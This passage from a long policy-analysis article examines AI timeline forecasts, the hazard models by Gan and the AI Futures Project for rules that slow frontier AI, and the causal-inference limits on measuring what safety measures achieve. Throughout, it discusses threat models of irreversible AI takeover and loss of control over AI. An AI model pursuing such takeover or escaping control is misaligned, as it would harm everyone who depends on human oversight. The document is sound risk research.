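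AI Futures Project largely accepted this criticism in August 2026 and added two other ways to set the date, one from company revenue and one from how much AI speeds up coding. The forecasters prefer the second, and a simplified version needs only three numbers. It takes the speed-up minus one, assumes that this quantity doubles at a steady rate, and asks when the speed-up reaches the level of an Automated Coder. Daniel Kokotajlo's values are a speed-up of 2 today, a doubling time of five months and a finish line of 20:

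log₂((20 − 1) ÷ (2 − 1)) × 5 months ≈ 21 months

Counting from August 2026, that gives May 2028. The date depends on the disputed speed-up figures. It would be September 2027 starting from the 4 that Anthropic's staff reported, or April 2030 starting from the 1.04 at the bottom of METR's range.

Kokotajlo finds it encouraging that all three methods put the milestone at about the same time. The agreement is some evidence for that timing, but the same few people chose the inputs to all three methods and already had dates in mind. They tried not to look at the results while choosing, but concede that they may still have been biased towards their existing views.

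### Why the past is a poor test

A forecaster would normally check such a model by starting it in a past year, such as 2018, and comparing its output with what happened. Kwa doubts that this is feasible, because the model mainly describes the effect of automation, and AI did very little AI research before 2025. If AI could do 10% of research tasks in some earlier year, the first equation with middle values gives research output about 2% higher than with no automation. No record of AI progress is precise enough to reveal a difference that small, so a version with strong feedback and one with none would fit the history equally well.

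Older forecasts provide a test of the inputs. A 2020 report by Ajeya Cotra, which estimated the compute needed for human-level AI by comparison with the human brain, had a median of 2050. A later model by Tom Davidson, which included automated research, gave 2040. Compute and algorithms then improved faster than Davidson had assumed, and with updated inputs the same model gives the late 2020s or early 2030s. Climate modellers similarly underestimated progress in solar panels, and in both fields the baselines built on these slow inputs looked cautious when they were published.

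AI Futures Project also grades its 2025 scenario, *AI 2027*, against what has happened since. In August it judged that events were unfolding at 70–90% of the scenario's pace. This tests how well the forecasters predict a world that has safety tests, export controls and new laws, so it can't show whether they would be right about a world without those measures.

### When the baseline moves more than the effect

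AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (April 2026) shows how quickly a projection can change. In about three months, Kokotajlo's median date for Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's moved from early 2032 to mid-2030. In its August proposals for slowing the American frontier, AI Futures Project estimated that the United States could achieve a delay of "at most a year or so" by acting alone. Both forecasts had shifted by at least that much.

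Suppose the United States had adopted a slowdown in January 2026 and Automated Coder then arrived in mid-2029. The policy would seem to have achieved nothing compared with Kokotajlo's December forecast, since the milestone came slightly earlier than predicted, but compared with the April forecast it would have delayed the milestone by a full year.

New evidence accounts for only part of the April revision. After METR published a revised set of tasks and results for new models, Kokotajlo cut the estimated doubling time of task length from 5.5 months to 4. The forecast had also required an Automated Coder to complete, with 80% reliability, tasks that take a person three years. Kokotajlo lowered this to one year after being impressed by Claude Opus 4.6. On a plain exponential trend with a four-month doubling time, that change alone brings the forecast date forward by about six months.

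Changes to a model can matter even more than changes to its inputs. When AI Futures Project rebuilt its model in December 2025, its median forecast date for fully automated coding became three to five years later. The forecasters said that the remodelling had changed their views more than any new evidence had. They then moved their dates more than a year earlier within a single quarter.

In the August update, the forecasters again moved their dates slightly earlier, and by then the team members' medians ranged from 2027 to 2030. They also clarified that they now forecast what happens if AI advances as fast as is technically feasible. Until then, their published notes had implied that they were predicting when milestones would really arrive, but some of them had been predicting when milestones would arrive if nobody slowed AI down.

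That makes the newer forecasts more useful as baselines but harder to compare with the older ones. They still don't match the specimen baseline, because "as fast as is technically feasible" rules out a government slowdown but doesn't specify whether companies keep testing their models or spending compute on safety research. Kwa's projection is also ambiguous. It starts from growth rates that developers achieved while doing safety work, so it is closer to a baseline in which current safety measures stay the same than to one in which they stop.

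A modeller can avoid much of the drift by running the baseline and the policy scenario in the same version of the same model. If a new doubling time moves both dates forward by a year, the gap between them may hardly change. This helps less when a revision changes the strength of the feedback, because a slowdown then has a different effect as well as a different starting date. It also works only when comparing two projections. Once the policy is in force, Automated Coder's actual arrival date is fixed, so every later revision of the baseline changes the estimate of what the policy achieved.

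## Comparing the baseline with paths that include safety measures

Climate researchers measure the effect of a carbon price by running the same model with and without it. The closest AI counterpart is a group of models that Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, published in October and November 2026. Gan built them around rules that the AI Futures Project proposed that August to slow American AI development, and took the key risk estimates from the same proposals.

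### Four ways to slow down

The proposals were a response to an open letter in which more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to "pace" automated AI development. The AI Futures Project spent most of a week working out what the United States could require of its own companies.

| Rule | What companies must do | Example setting |
|---|---|---|
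| Pause | Stop improving frontier models, including unreleased ones | All compute serves outside customers |
| Compute minimums | Reserve compute for customers and for published safety research | 70% for customers and 25% for safety, which leaves 5% for capability research |
| Model lag | Use only older models to help with AI research | Models that finished training at least nine months earlier |
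| Risk ceiling | Stay under a monthly limit on risk, as judged by independent assessors | 1% existential risk per company per month |

The group would start with the pause, which needs little preparation, then adopt either compute minimums or the model lag, and eventually aim for the risk ceiling. Fixed compute shares add most of their extra time while AI is still fairly weak, but the group thinks time is more useful later, when mistakes are more dangerous and AI can do more of the safety research. A ceiling would let companies move quickly while risk is low and would reward them for choosing safer designs. But it depends on the assessors' judgment, which companies would try to influence and a malicious government could abuse.

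The model lag slows development a lot if advances in AI greatly speed up further AI research, and much less if they don't. People who doubt this feedback should therefore expect little delay from the rule, which might make it easier to agree on. Any estimate of the rule's effect is also uncertain because the strength of the feedback in the baseline projection is uncertain.

In an August 2026 report, the Institute for Progress, a think tank, says "pacing" is vague and finds only limited evidence that partly automated research is already speeding AI up. It suggests deciding in advance which kinds of automated research would be dangerous, and moving compute and staff to safety work or serving customers only if companies cross a set threshold. AI could then improve much faster than today and still count as "paced", so comparing its speed with today's would miss the policy's effect. If no company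 ever crossed the threshold, the policy path would be almost identical to the baseline.

### Capability, safety knowledge and hazard

Gan's model covers the period between two milestones. It starts at Automated Coder, when AI has fully automated software engineering, and ends when AI beats top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Capability, F, runs from 0 at the start to 1 at the end:

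monthly growth of F = φ(F) × √(x × K)

K is the developer's total compute, which doubles every six months under every rule, and x is the share that goes to capability research. Because of the square root, four times the compute only doubles the speed of research. The term φ(F) represents the feedback from AI doing AI research, and it rises tenfold over the period.

At full speed, with half of compute going to capability research, the period lasts 18 months. If that share falls to 5%, as in the AI Futures Project's example, the equation gives about 33 months, which is less than double even though the share is a tenth of what it was. The AI Futures Project also assumes that safety research advances capability as much as another 5% of compute would. This shortens the period to about 28 months, removing about a third of the delay.

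Safety research adds to a stock of knowledge, S:

monthly growth of S = σ × (½ + ½ × √(s ÷ 5%))

Here s is the share of compute used for safety research, and σ is how much knowledge a month of research produces when s is at its usual 5%. The first ½ is the learning that needs no dedicated compute. Raising the safety share fivefold, to 25%, makes learning only about 1.6 times as fast.

Capability and knowledge together determine the hazard rate, which here is the monthly chance of an irreversible loss of control over AI:

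hazard = (h(F) + k(F) × monthly growth of F) × e^(−S)

The term h(F) is the danger of having a model of capability F in use for a month. The term k(F) is the danger of each step up in capability, since nobody knows the properties of the stronger model. Safety knowledge, S, reduces both by the same proportion, and every 0.69 added to S halves the hazard. If developers slow down, they therefore know more about safety when they reach each level of capability, but dangerous models are also in use for more months.

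The cumulative hazard, H, is the sum of the hazard over the whole period, and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H). For example, a hazard of 1% a month for a year gives an H of 0.12, or a probability of about 11%. Gan's baseline excludes any hazard after the period ends, which assumes that AI still under control at that point can help keep its successors safe.

### The effect is an input

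The 18 months come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, which also puts the chance of an irreversible AI takeover at 75% if development continues at full speed. In this example, a risk ceiling enforced through independent assessment, which the group calls a safety-case regime, would lower that chance to around 40% while keeping the United States ahead of China. The group gives the numbers "for the sake of example" and says it is highly uncertain about both how fast AI will develop and how hard it will be to make it pursue the goals its developers intend.

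Even the 1% monthly ceiling is imprecise, because it depends on how long the period lasts. A 40% risk is a cumulative hazard of 0.51. Spread over three companies and 18 months, that is 0.95% per company per month, close to the group's figure. But if the regime extended the period to 30 months, keeping the same total risk would mean a ceiling of only 0.57% per company per month.

Gan scales the two danger terms so that full speed gives a 75% risk, then chooses σ so that the regime gives 40%. To do this, Gan represents the regime as a 12-month pause at the start, during which safety research continues as usual and compute stands still:

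1.386 × e^(−12σ) + hazard during the pause = 0.511

In the equation, 1.386 is the cumulative hazard of the full-speed path, and 0.511 is the cumulative hazard that corresponds to a 40% risk. The pause itself adds only 0.018, because the first model is not yet very dangerous. The solution is σ = 0.086, so each month of safety research removes 8.3% of all later hazard. If the AI Futures Project had guessed a 60% risk instead of 40%, the monthly reduction would be 3.6%.

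The fall from 75% to 40% is therefore an input to the model, so it can't be evidence that the regime works. A climate modeller would be doing the same by tuning a model until a carbon price produced the cut in emissions that its supporters expected. Gan calls the numbers judgments and says that nobody has measured the productivity of safety research in units of hazard. The model is still useful for working out what those judgments imply. When Gan simulates a risk ceiling directly, instead of representing it as an early pause, it lowers the risk only to 64.5%, which falls short of what the AI Futures Project expected. This is because the simulated ceiling holds developers back near the end, when each extra month with a dangerous model adds a lot of risk. Developers might comply in a better way than Gan assumes, for instance by moving compute from customers to safety research.

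### Safety work already on the full-speed path

On the full-speed path, what developers learn about safety lowers the hazard at the end of the path from 5.6 to 1.20 a month. The cumulative figures depend heavily on whether the baseline includes that knowledge.

| Path | Cumulative hazard | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Full speed, nobody learns anything about safety | 5.50 | 99.6% |
| Full speed, no compute for safety research | 2.74 | 93.5% |
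| Full speed, 5% of compute for safety research | 1.39 | 75% |
| Safety-case regime | 0.51 | 40% |

Gan gives the 93.5% figure for a world in which safety research is half as productive. The figure also applies to a world with no safety compute if the freed 5% goes to customers, because half of the learning then continues.

Ordinary safety research cuts cumulative hazard by 1.35, and the regime cuts it by 0.88. But the research lowers the probability of catastrophe by only 18.5 percentage points, while the regime lowers it by 35. The order reverses because the same cut in hazard lowers the probability less when catastrophe is almost certain. A funder deciding whether to keep paying for existing safety research should start from the second row, and a legislator considering a new rule should start from the third. All the rows depend on the same σ, so the estimated value of ordinary safety research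 also depends on the AI Futures Project's guess about the regime.

### The same cut from a lower baseline

Many people would put the baseline risk well below 75%. Gan cites the forecasting group Samotsvety, which gave a 25% chance of a takeover by misaligned AI before 2100, and surveys of AI researchers with medians of 5–10%. These figures cover different events and periods, so they aren't direct substitutes, but they show how wide the disagreement is.

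The regime cuts cumulative hazard from 1.39 to 0.51, leaving about 37% of it. If it made the same proportional cut from any baseline, the remaining risk would be:

risk with the regime = 1 − (1 − baseline risk)^0.37

The table applies this formula to other baselines. Apart from the 75% row, the results are original calculations, not estimates by the AI Futures Project.

| Baseline risk | Cumulative hazard | Risk with the regime | Gain (percentage points) |
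|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 3.00 | 67% | 28 |
| 75% | 1.39 | 40% | 35 |
| 25% | 0.29 | 10% | 15 |
| 10% | 0.11 | 3.8% | 6 |
| 5% | 0.05 | 1.9% | 3 |

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) makes the same conversion for a 25% baseline and also gets 10%. The same policy therefore lowers estimated risk by 35 percentage points for someone who starts at 75% and by 15 points for someone who starts at 25%, even though they agree about its effect on the hazard. The AI Futures Project's baseline also happens to make the policy look more effective, because the percentage-point gain from this proportional cut is largest at a baseline risk of about 79%.

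A tonne of CO2 avoided prevents roughly the same warming on a high-emission path as on a low one, which makes this comparison easier for climate researchers. An AI researcher should report both the proportional cut in hazard and the change in probability, and show the change in probability for several baselines. Treating the proportional cut as the same for every baseline is also an assumption. If the risk is low because AI is easy to align, ordinary safety work may already have done most of what research can do, and an extra year of research would remove a smaller share of the remaining risk.

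### How the rules compare

In the earlier paper, Gan sets each delaying rule so that no level of capability arrives more than 12 months late. That is about how long the AI Futures Project thinks China would need to catch up if American development halted. The table shows the remaining risk for two levels of safety productivity. In both cases, Gan rescales the dangers so that development at full speed carries a 75% risk.

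| Rule | Risk with σ as fitted | Risk with σ a quarter as high |
|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 75% | 75% |
| Compute minimums | 16% | 60% |
| 12-month pause, freed compute goes to safety | 20% | 54% |
| More safety compute, taken from customers | 46% | 68% |
| 12-month pause, all compute goes to customers | 63% | 69% |
| Risk ceiling | 65% | over 99% |
| Model lag | 68% | 87% |

Moving compute into safety research early works best in both columns. The ceiling and the lag can raise the risk because they add months at high capability, when weak safety research gives little protection. If safety research produced nothing, even the compute minimums would raise the risk by about 5 points.

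The table's ranking assumes that a month of safety research is as productive at the start of the period as at the end. If its productivity instead triples as AI improves, the risk ceiling leaves a risk of 10%, the lowest of the six rules. The AI Futures Project prefers a risk ceiling, which delays AI late in the period, because it expects smarter AI to help with safety research by then. Its apparent disagreement with the ranking is therefore about how fast safety research improves, which the model takes as given.

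### When other countries copy or race

The comparison so far has involved only one developer, but a slowdown in AI would have effects across borders, as climate policy does. Carbon leakage occurs when a policy in one country raises emissions in another. In the first section's invented country, a clean-power policy cut emissions by 13.2 million tonnes. If steelmakers moved abroad to escape higher prices and emitted 3 million tonnes there, global emissions would fall by 10.2 million tonnes. Spillovers can also help, as when German subsidies made solar panels cheaper everywhere.

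An American slowdown could have both kinds of effect on China. Chinese developers would have less to copy, which would slow them down, but they could also catch up and take the lead in developing dangerous AI. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, adds such a follower to the model:

follower's monthly progress = own research + δ × gap to the leader

The second term is diffusion, or progress from copying the leader's methods and models. It closes 10.6% of the gap each month, so it weakens as the follower gets closer. The follower starts six months behind and gets 81% of its initial progress from diffusion. If the leader halts, the follower also slows because it soon has little left to copy, and it takes 12 months to catch up instead of about six.

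The 81% is also fitted. The AI Futures Project estimated that the raw American lead is four to eight months and that China would take about a year to catch up if the United States halted. Gan calculates how much copying would make both estimates true. In a simplified version with constant research speed, a four-month lead implies a diffusion share of 94%, a six-month lead implies 80%, and an eight-month lead implies 58%.

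Sources disagree about how much of China's AI progress depends on American models. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* argues that most Chinese advances probably don't come from copying, since researchers in China publish more than 40% of the world's AI papers and about half of all AI researchers were born and educated there. Those figures show that China has a lot of talent, but not how much a particular Chinese model depends on American ones. *America First*, an online essay, leans the other way and suggests that if Chinese progress depends on American models, the United States might be able to slow AI progress worldwide without a treaty. The essay acknowledges that this is speculation and calls for someone to measure the share.

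Adding the follower changes which domestic rules look useful. The next table gives the risk of a catastrophe starting in either country while the follower continues at full speed. In the middle column, all danger ends when one country completes the period. In the last column, the follower remains dangerous until it also completes the period.

| Leader's rule | Global risk if the first to finish ends the danger | Global risk if the follower carries on |
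|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 80% | 99% |
| 12-month pause, freed compute goes to safety | 29% | 94% |
| Compute minimums (5% capability research, 25% safety) | 41% | 86% |
| More safety compute, taken from customers | 57% | 99% |
| Model lag | 87% | 97% |
| Risk ceiling | 97% | 99% |

The risk ceiling lowers the risk from the leader's own AI from 75% to 65% if the follower is ignored, but it raises global risk from 80% to 97% when the follower races. The model lag also appears to reduce the leader's own risk, but it raises global risk to 87%. Carbon leakage usually only reduces a policy's benefit, whereas the spillover here makes both rules harmful overall. Both slow the leader late in the period, which gives the follower time to reach the same high capability with much less safety knowledge. Under the ceiling, the follower's share of the global risk rises from 13 percentage points to 47.

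The last column shows that these results depend heavily on an assumption about what happens after the period ends. The same 12-month pause lowers global risk by 51 points if the first country to finish can end the danger everywhere, but by only 5 points if it can't.

Gan's follower also responds to the leader only by copying it. The AI Futures Project defends domestic pacing partly by arguing that China might respond well. China may also want AI to develop safely and adopt similar rules, and American experience with such rules would make a later agreement easier. If China did start to overtake, the United States could speed up again. The group also points out that American companies can't yet protect their models against spies from a powerful state. Racing ahead might hand China the most dangerous models almost at once, while slowing down and improving security could even leave the United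 States with a larger lead when it matters. A larger lead is plausible, but it depends on companies using the time to fix their security, so a scenario that includes this benefit should also include the security work.

### Spillovers between companies

Competition within a country also affects the baseline. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan models three companies that each gain from arriving first but bear only part of the risk they create. In the model, they get through the period in 18 months, with a 75% risk of catastrophe. A common limit on capability research, chosen to suit all three, would lengthen the period to 69 months and cut the risk to about 4%. Here too the baseline is partly an input to the model, because Gan sets the companies' desire to win at the level that makes them devote half their compute to capability research.

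If one company adopts the common limit alone, its rivals slow down only partly, and risk falls much less than it would if they all adopted it. Testing each company's restraint separately and adding up the results would therefore understate what a common rule can do. The same model is useful for deciding how to treat the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six leading AI and chip companies signed in September 2026. The accord commits them to safety controls and audits but sets no limit on speed, so a baseline of current measures should include the audits but no slowdown.

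Safety rules can also shift effort along the supply chain. In *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) model a developer that builds a general-purpose AI and a specialist that adapts it for a particular use, such as in hospitals. Suppose the two face the same costs and split the revenue equally, and that without regulation each adds 0.5 points of safety, for a total of 1.0. A regulator then requires the specialist's finished product to reach at least 0.9. The developer can now spend nothing on safety, because the specialist has to make up the difference. The specialist stops at 0.9, so the rule makes the product less safe. In the model, suitable standards for both companies avoid this and can leave both better off. A baseline that held the developer's safety spending fixed would miss this effect.

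### Compute that builds up during a pause

Companies can keep installing chips during a pause on capability research. In Gan's model, compute quadruples during a 12-month pause, which doubles the speed of research once it resumes. If a developer pauses at the start and then returns to its usual division of compute, the next level of capability arrives 12 months late but the last one only 5.2 months late. Anyone who claims that a pause delays progress by a year therefore needs to specify the milestone.

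A pause could lower or raise the risk, depending on when it starts. Even if safety research taught developers nothing, a 12-month pause at the start would lower the risk from 75% to about 70%, because they would then pass through the most dangerous levels faster. A pause that began after month 12.8 would raise the risk, because the model in use during the pause would already be too dangerous. Both results assume that a given step in capability is equally dangerous at any speed. If faster steps are riskier, rapid progress after a pause could cancel the reduction in risk.

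The AI Futures Project worries about this sprint and calls the unused compute "dry tinder". It considers the problem more serious for an international agreement, which could last for years and then collapse, than for a domestic pause of about a year. It has proposed that countries in an international agreement be able to destroy each other's compute if the agreement breaks down.

Developers could also put the extra compute into safety. After a year's pause, Gan's developer can follow its original research schedule with an eighth of its compute instead of half. If all compute goes to safety during the pause and all spare compute goes there afterwards, the risk falls to 2% with σ as fitted, or 8% with σ at 0.69 times that value. Customers would get no service for 30 months, so this is more a theoretical limit than a likely policy.

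When two countries pause AI research together, growing compute shortens the time each has to respond if the other cheats. *Agreements Have a Clock* models this with a leader and a follower. If the follower secretly resumed research on the first day of the pause, it would need 12 months to catch up. After a year of honest pausing it would need 8.6 months, and after two years 5.7, even though neither country's AI had improved. As this time shrinks, detecting cheating early enough requires more intensive monitoring. With the values Gan chose for each country's gains and costs, monitoring stops being worth its cost after 18.9 months. If it cost half as much, it would remain worthwhile until at least month 31.8. From then on, the leader would restart on schedule, at the end of the planned 36-month pause, before a cheating follower could catch up. A baseline that assumes one side breaks the agreement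 would therefore have to be recalculated as each country adds chips.

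## Why the effect of safety measures is hard to identify

Outside a computer model, only one of the baseline and the policy scenario can happen. Statisticians write the effect of a measure as a difference between two potential outcomes:

effect = Y(with measures) − Y(without measures)

Y is any outcome at a stated date, such as the best model's task length or the number of serious incidents in 2027. Because developers take safety measures, researchers can observe Y(with measures) but never the baseline, Y(without measures).

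Jerzy Neyman introduced potential-outcomes notation in 1923 for randomised experiments, and Rubin (1974), in *Estimating Causal Effects of Treatments in Randomized and Nonrandomized Studies*, extended it to non-randomised studies. Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, used the term "Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference" for the impossibility of observing the same unit both with and without the treatment. Causal claims are still possible, but each one needs an assumption about the outcome that didn't happen, and researchers usually can't test that assumption.

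The scenario without safety measures also has to describe something that somebody could do. Rubin (2008), in *For Objective Causal Inference, Design Trumps Analysis*, puts this as "No causation without manipulation". For example, "OpenAI without tests for dangerous abilities from 1 December 2026" is specific enough to have an outcome, but "OpenAI without a safety culture" is too vague. The specimen baseline therefore lists its settings one by one.

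Researchers have several ways to fill in the missing outcome, and each depends on an assumption that is doubtful for AI.

| Assumption | What it would allow | Why it is doubtful for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Stability over time | Comparing one developer before and after a measure | The developer's growth rate would have changed anyway |
| Similar units | Comparing a developer that took the measure with one that didn't | Developers differ in compute, staff and customers |
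| Independent assignment | Comparing averages across many developers | Developers choose their own measures, and there are few developers |
| No interference | Treating each developer as a separate case | Developers copy and race one another |
| Constant effect | Applying an average to a particular developer | A test may matter far more for a stronger model |

Holland illustrates the first assumption with a light switch. Someone who flicks it and sees the light come on can safely conclude that the switch turned it on, because nothing else in the room changed in that second. But a safety measure takes months to have an effect, and a frontier developer changes many other things in that time.

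### One world and a handful of developers

More data would not reveal the effect of safety measures, because even a century of perfect records from a world with them would contain no observations of a world without them. This is an identification problem. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined*, distinguishes identification problems, which remain even in an infinitely large sample, from statistical imprecision, which shrinks as a sample grows.

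Nobody can observe the effect of a safety measure on a single developer. Holland's statistical solution is to estimate the average effect over a large population instead, but frontier AI has perhaps six leading developers. Suppose three of them could be chosen at random to adopt a measure. The clearest possible result would be that those three then had the three slowest growth rates, but this would happen by chance one time in 20 even if the measure did nothing.

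Some measures have no comparison group. Rubin requires every unit to have had some chance of getting the treatment and some chance of not getting it. If every leading developer trains its models to refuse dangerous requests, researchers can't compare them with a leading developer that doesn't. They could use a small developer instead, but its models differ in many other ways.

Climate researchers face the same problem as AI researchers because, as Manski points out, nobody can observe how the climate would have changed over the past century if emissions had taken another path. But climate researchers have two advantages that AI researchers lack. They know the physics that links emissions to warming, and they can study how policy affects emissions using decades of statistics from nearly 200 countries.

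### Capability growth leads to safety measures

Developers often adopt safety measures because their models have become more capable. Several companies added safeguards against biological weapons for this reason in 2025, and some safety frameworks tie safeguards to capability thresholds. Safety measures and capability will therefore rise together whether the measures slow progress, speed it up or have no effect on it.

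Holland gives a formula for the resulting error:

apparent effect = true effect + difference that would have existed anyway

Suppose a testing regime slows any developer that adopts it by 2 index points a year. The developers that adopt it have fast-improving models and would otherwise have gained 20 points a year. The others gain 12. Researchers see the adopters gaining 18 points and the others 12, so testing appears to add 6 points a year. The true effect is −2, but the comparison also includes the 8 points a year by which the adopters would have outpaced the others without testing.

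Difference-in-differences, which compares changes instead of levels, often removes this kind of error. It assumes that both groups would have followed parallel trends without the measure. Manski calls this assumption questionable in general, and here it would be false. If both groups had gained 12 points a year until the adopters' models began improving faster, the adopters' growth rose by 6 points and the others' didn't change, so the method gives the same wrong answer of +6.

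In climate policy, the same problem tends to produce the opposite error. A government is more likely to ban new coal plants once solar power is cheap, when companies would have built fewer of them anyway, so a simple comparison overstates the ban's effect. For AI, a simple comparison makes a measure that slows capability look harmless or even helpful to growth.

### Measures that arrive with other changes

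A new frontier model usually combines more compute, new training methods and new safeguards, all released at once. If a developer's last four models each had more of all three, no statistical method can determine how much of the improvement came from each. Researchers need cases in which only one of the three changed.

Climate researchers had similar difficulty explaining why emissions fell below the old high scenario. Van Vuuren and colleagues name several causes without estimating how much each contributed. They note that many different scenarios could produce similar emissions, so researchers can't tell from an emissions record which combination of causes produced it. But countries adopted carbon prices in different years, while solar panels became cheaper for all of them, so comparing countries can help separate the two effects. Leading AI developers tend to adopt similar methods within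 months of one another, which leaves less variation to compare.

Informed people can disagree widely about the effect of a single method, such as training on human feedback. Paul Christiano, who helped to develop it, argued in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023) that training on good sample dialogues would have had a very similar effect. One commenter disagreed and guessed that ChatGPT alone had done as much for capability research as an extra $10 billion of investment. The reply was that people had underestimated language models and would have found out sooner or later, probably when GPT-4 came out. In a parallel discussion on the forum LessWrong, a reader thought good sample dialogues would have been much harder to produce and would have given developers less control over what the model said.

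Everyone in that debate knew what had happened, but they disagreed about how soon someone else would have found a substitute. Conjecture's *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* disputes the general claim that others would soon have done the same work, arguing that markets come close to efficiency only under heavy competition. That objection is stronger for the years before ChatGPT, when few companies competed to sell chatbots, than it is for today.

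### Developers act before a rule applies

A law can change behaviour before it takes effect. Suppose a government announces a testing law a year in advance. There were 100 harmful incidents in the year before the announcement, 60 in the year between the announcement and the start date, and 50 in the first year of the law. Comparing the years on either side of the start date gives a reduction of 10. Comparing the first year of the law with the year before the announcement gives a reduction of 50, but other causes have more time to contribute over that longer period.

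Anticipation can also have the opposite effect. A company might release a model early to avoid the new tests, which would raise incidents just before the start date and make the law look more effective than it is. Climate modellers face the same choice of dates because investors with foresight respond to a carbon tax before it begins. A mine owner, for example, may sell more coal before the tax makes it harder to sell.

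It is often unclear whether AI developers were anticipating a law. Leading developers helped shape the voluntary commitments they made at the 2024 Seoul summit, which included publishing safety frameworks. The largest companies already had frameworks when California's law took effect in 2026, so comparing them before and after the law would show little change.

Companies may have written their safety frameworks because they expected laws, in which case the laws deserve much of the credit. Or companies might have written them anyway, and legislators copied them. The dates are consistent with both explanations. Company documents from the time might help distinguish between them, especially if they record which legal risks managers were discussing.

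### Precautions that would have come anyway

Without AI safety laws, developers would still have had reasons to be careful. A bank won't buy a model that leaks its customers' data, an insurer may refuse to cover a company that does no testing, and a court can award damages to people injured by a product. A serious accident would strengthen all these pressures. Developers would therefore have taken some precautions anyway, though probably later and mostly against harms to paying customers.

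Holland stresses that the effect of a cause is always relative to some other cause. Suppose a world with no precautions would have 100 serious incidents a year, a world with only liability law and demanding customers would have 60, and a world that also has a testing law would have 40. The testing law then prevents 20 incidents a year. Comparing it with the world with no precautions would give 60, overstating its effect threefold.

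The effect of a safety law also changes over time. If customers without the law would start to demand tests only after a disaster, the law prevents a great deal before the date of that disaster and little afterwards. An estimate for one year therefore doesn't apply to other years, and we can only guess when the disaster would have happened.

In the specimen baseline, customers react to accidents but developers stop testing for dangerous abilities. These two settings could conflict, because after a bad enough accident customers would demand the tests that the baseline rules out. A modeller would have to either suppress that reaction or accept that the baseline now includes new safety measures.

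Some coal plants would have closed without any climate policy, because cities wanted cleaner air or because the plants were old, so a climate baseline should include those closures. They are easier to estimate than the precautions AI developers would have taken anyway. Engineers know roughly how long a coal plant lasts, but no one has seen how the market reacts to a catastrophic AI accident.

### When one developer's measures change another's outcome

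The notation Y(with) and Y(without) gives each developer two potential outcomes, which is enough only if a developer's outcome doesn't depend on other developers' measures. Rubin calls this condition the stable unit-treatment value assumption (SUTVA). If six developers each either adopt a measure or don't, there are 2⁶ = 64 possible combinations. If each developer's outcome depends on the whole combination, each developer has 64 potential outcomes instead of two, and researchers observe one of them.

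*Thoughts on SUTVA (Part I)*, a Harvard blog post, quotes Rubin on the two most common ways the stable unit treatment value assumption fails. Either units interfere with each other or the treatment comes in versions of different strength. Both problems apply to safety frameworks. According to *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (2025), OpenAI's framework influences the standards that other developers adopt. If OpenAI tightened its tests and a rival copied them, a comparison of the two companies would show no effect, even though the change had made both safer.

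The same paper separates what a safety framework claims from what it commits the company to, and criticises OpenAI's framework for allowing the chief executive to override safety recommendations. Another company's framework might not allow that. The label "has a safety framework" therefore covers several different treatments, and the average effect across companies may not match the effect of any one of them.

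With only six developers, a model of the spillovers between them would mostly reflect prior assumptions about how large the spillovers are, because there would be little data to correct those assumptions. *Epidemiologist Donna Spiegelman sez* (2026), a post on a Columbia University statistics blog, reports Spiegelman's view that spillovers are no longer hard to model. The blogger agrees and recommends modelling them directly, with reasonable prior assumptions about their size. This is good advice for a vaccine trial in hundreds of villages, which provides enough data to correct a poor assumption. Climate researchers also have more data, because they can use trade statistics to help trace how a policy in one country moves steel production to another.

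### Two models that fit the same history

Because of these problems, it can be unclear even whether safety measures speed up or slow down growth. In Kwa's model for METR, compute grows by a factor of 2.6 a year and algorithmic efficiency by a factor of 5, so effective compute grows by a factor of 13. Developers achieved that growth while doing safety work, so these rates don't show how fast growth would have been without it.

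In a cost model, safety work takes 5% of research compute and contributes nothing to capability. Stopping it would leave capability research with 1 ÷ 0.95 = 1.053 times as much compute. The middle values in Kwa's model give compute an exponent of about 0.69, so research output rises by a factor of 1.053^0.69 = 1.036. If the logarithm of efficiency then grows 3.6% faster:

2.6 × 5^1.036 = 2.6 × 5.30 = 13.8 times a year

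In a contribution model, safety work takes a negligible amount of compute, but alignment methods such as training on human feedback supply a tenth of all gains in algorithmic efficiency, measured in logarithms. Without them:

2.6 × 5^0.9 = 2.6 × 4.26 = 11.1 times a year

| | Cost model | Contribution model |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly growth with safety work (observed) | 13 times | 13 times |
| Yearly growth without safety work | 13.8 times | 11.1 times |
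| Effect of safety work on a year's progress | About 8 days lost | About 24 days gained |

Both models fit the observed growth perfectly, and would continue to fit it as long as developers did the same share of safety work. Their predictions differ only if that share changes, and nobody has observed growth under a different share.

The calculation assumes that compute would still grow by a factor of 2.6 a year without safety work, that nobody would find a substitute for the missing methods, and that diminishing returns don't matter within a year. The first assumption favours neither model, but it could be badly wrong, because if the commenter was right about ChatGPT and the $10 billion, human feedback also brought in money for chips. The one-tenth share of algorithmic gains attributed to safety work is illustrative, since no one has measured the actual share.

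Safety work probably both takes compute away from capability work and contributes to capability gains. If it takes 5% of compute and supplies a tenth of algorithmic gains, growth without it would be 11.7 times a year. The two effects cancel when safety work supplies about 3.5% of algorithmic gains, so a fairly small contribution is enough for it to speed up capability growth overall.

Whitfill and Wu (2025) ran into a real case of this kind in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, when they asked whether AI companies can replace research compute with more researchers. They fitted two models to 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Each model gives an elasticity of substitution, which is above 1 if compute and labour can easily replace each other and below 1 if research needs both.

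The first model counts raw compute and gives an elasticity of 2.58. The second counts how many experiments near the size of a frontier model the compute could support, and gives −0.10. The theory doesn't allow negative values, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments. The models account for 86% and 98% of the variation in the data, yet a self-sustaining explosion in AI software is plausible under the first and implausible under the second.

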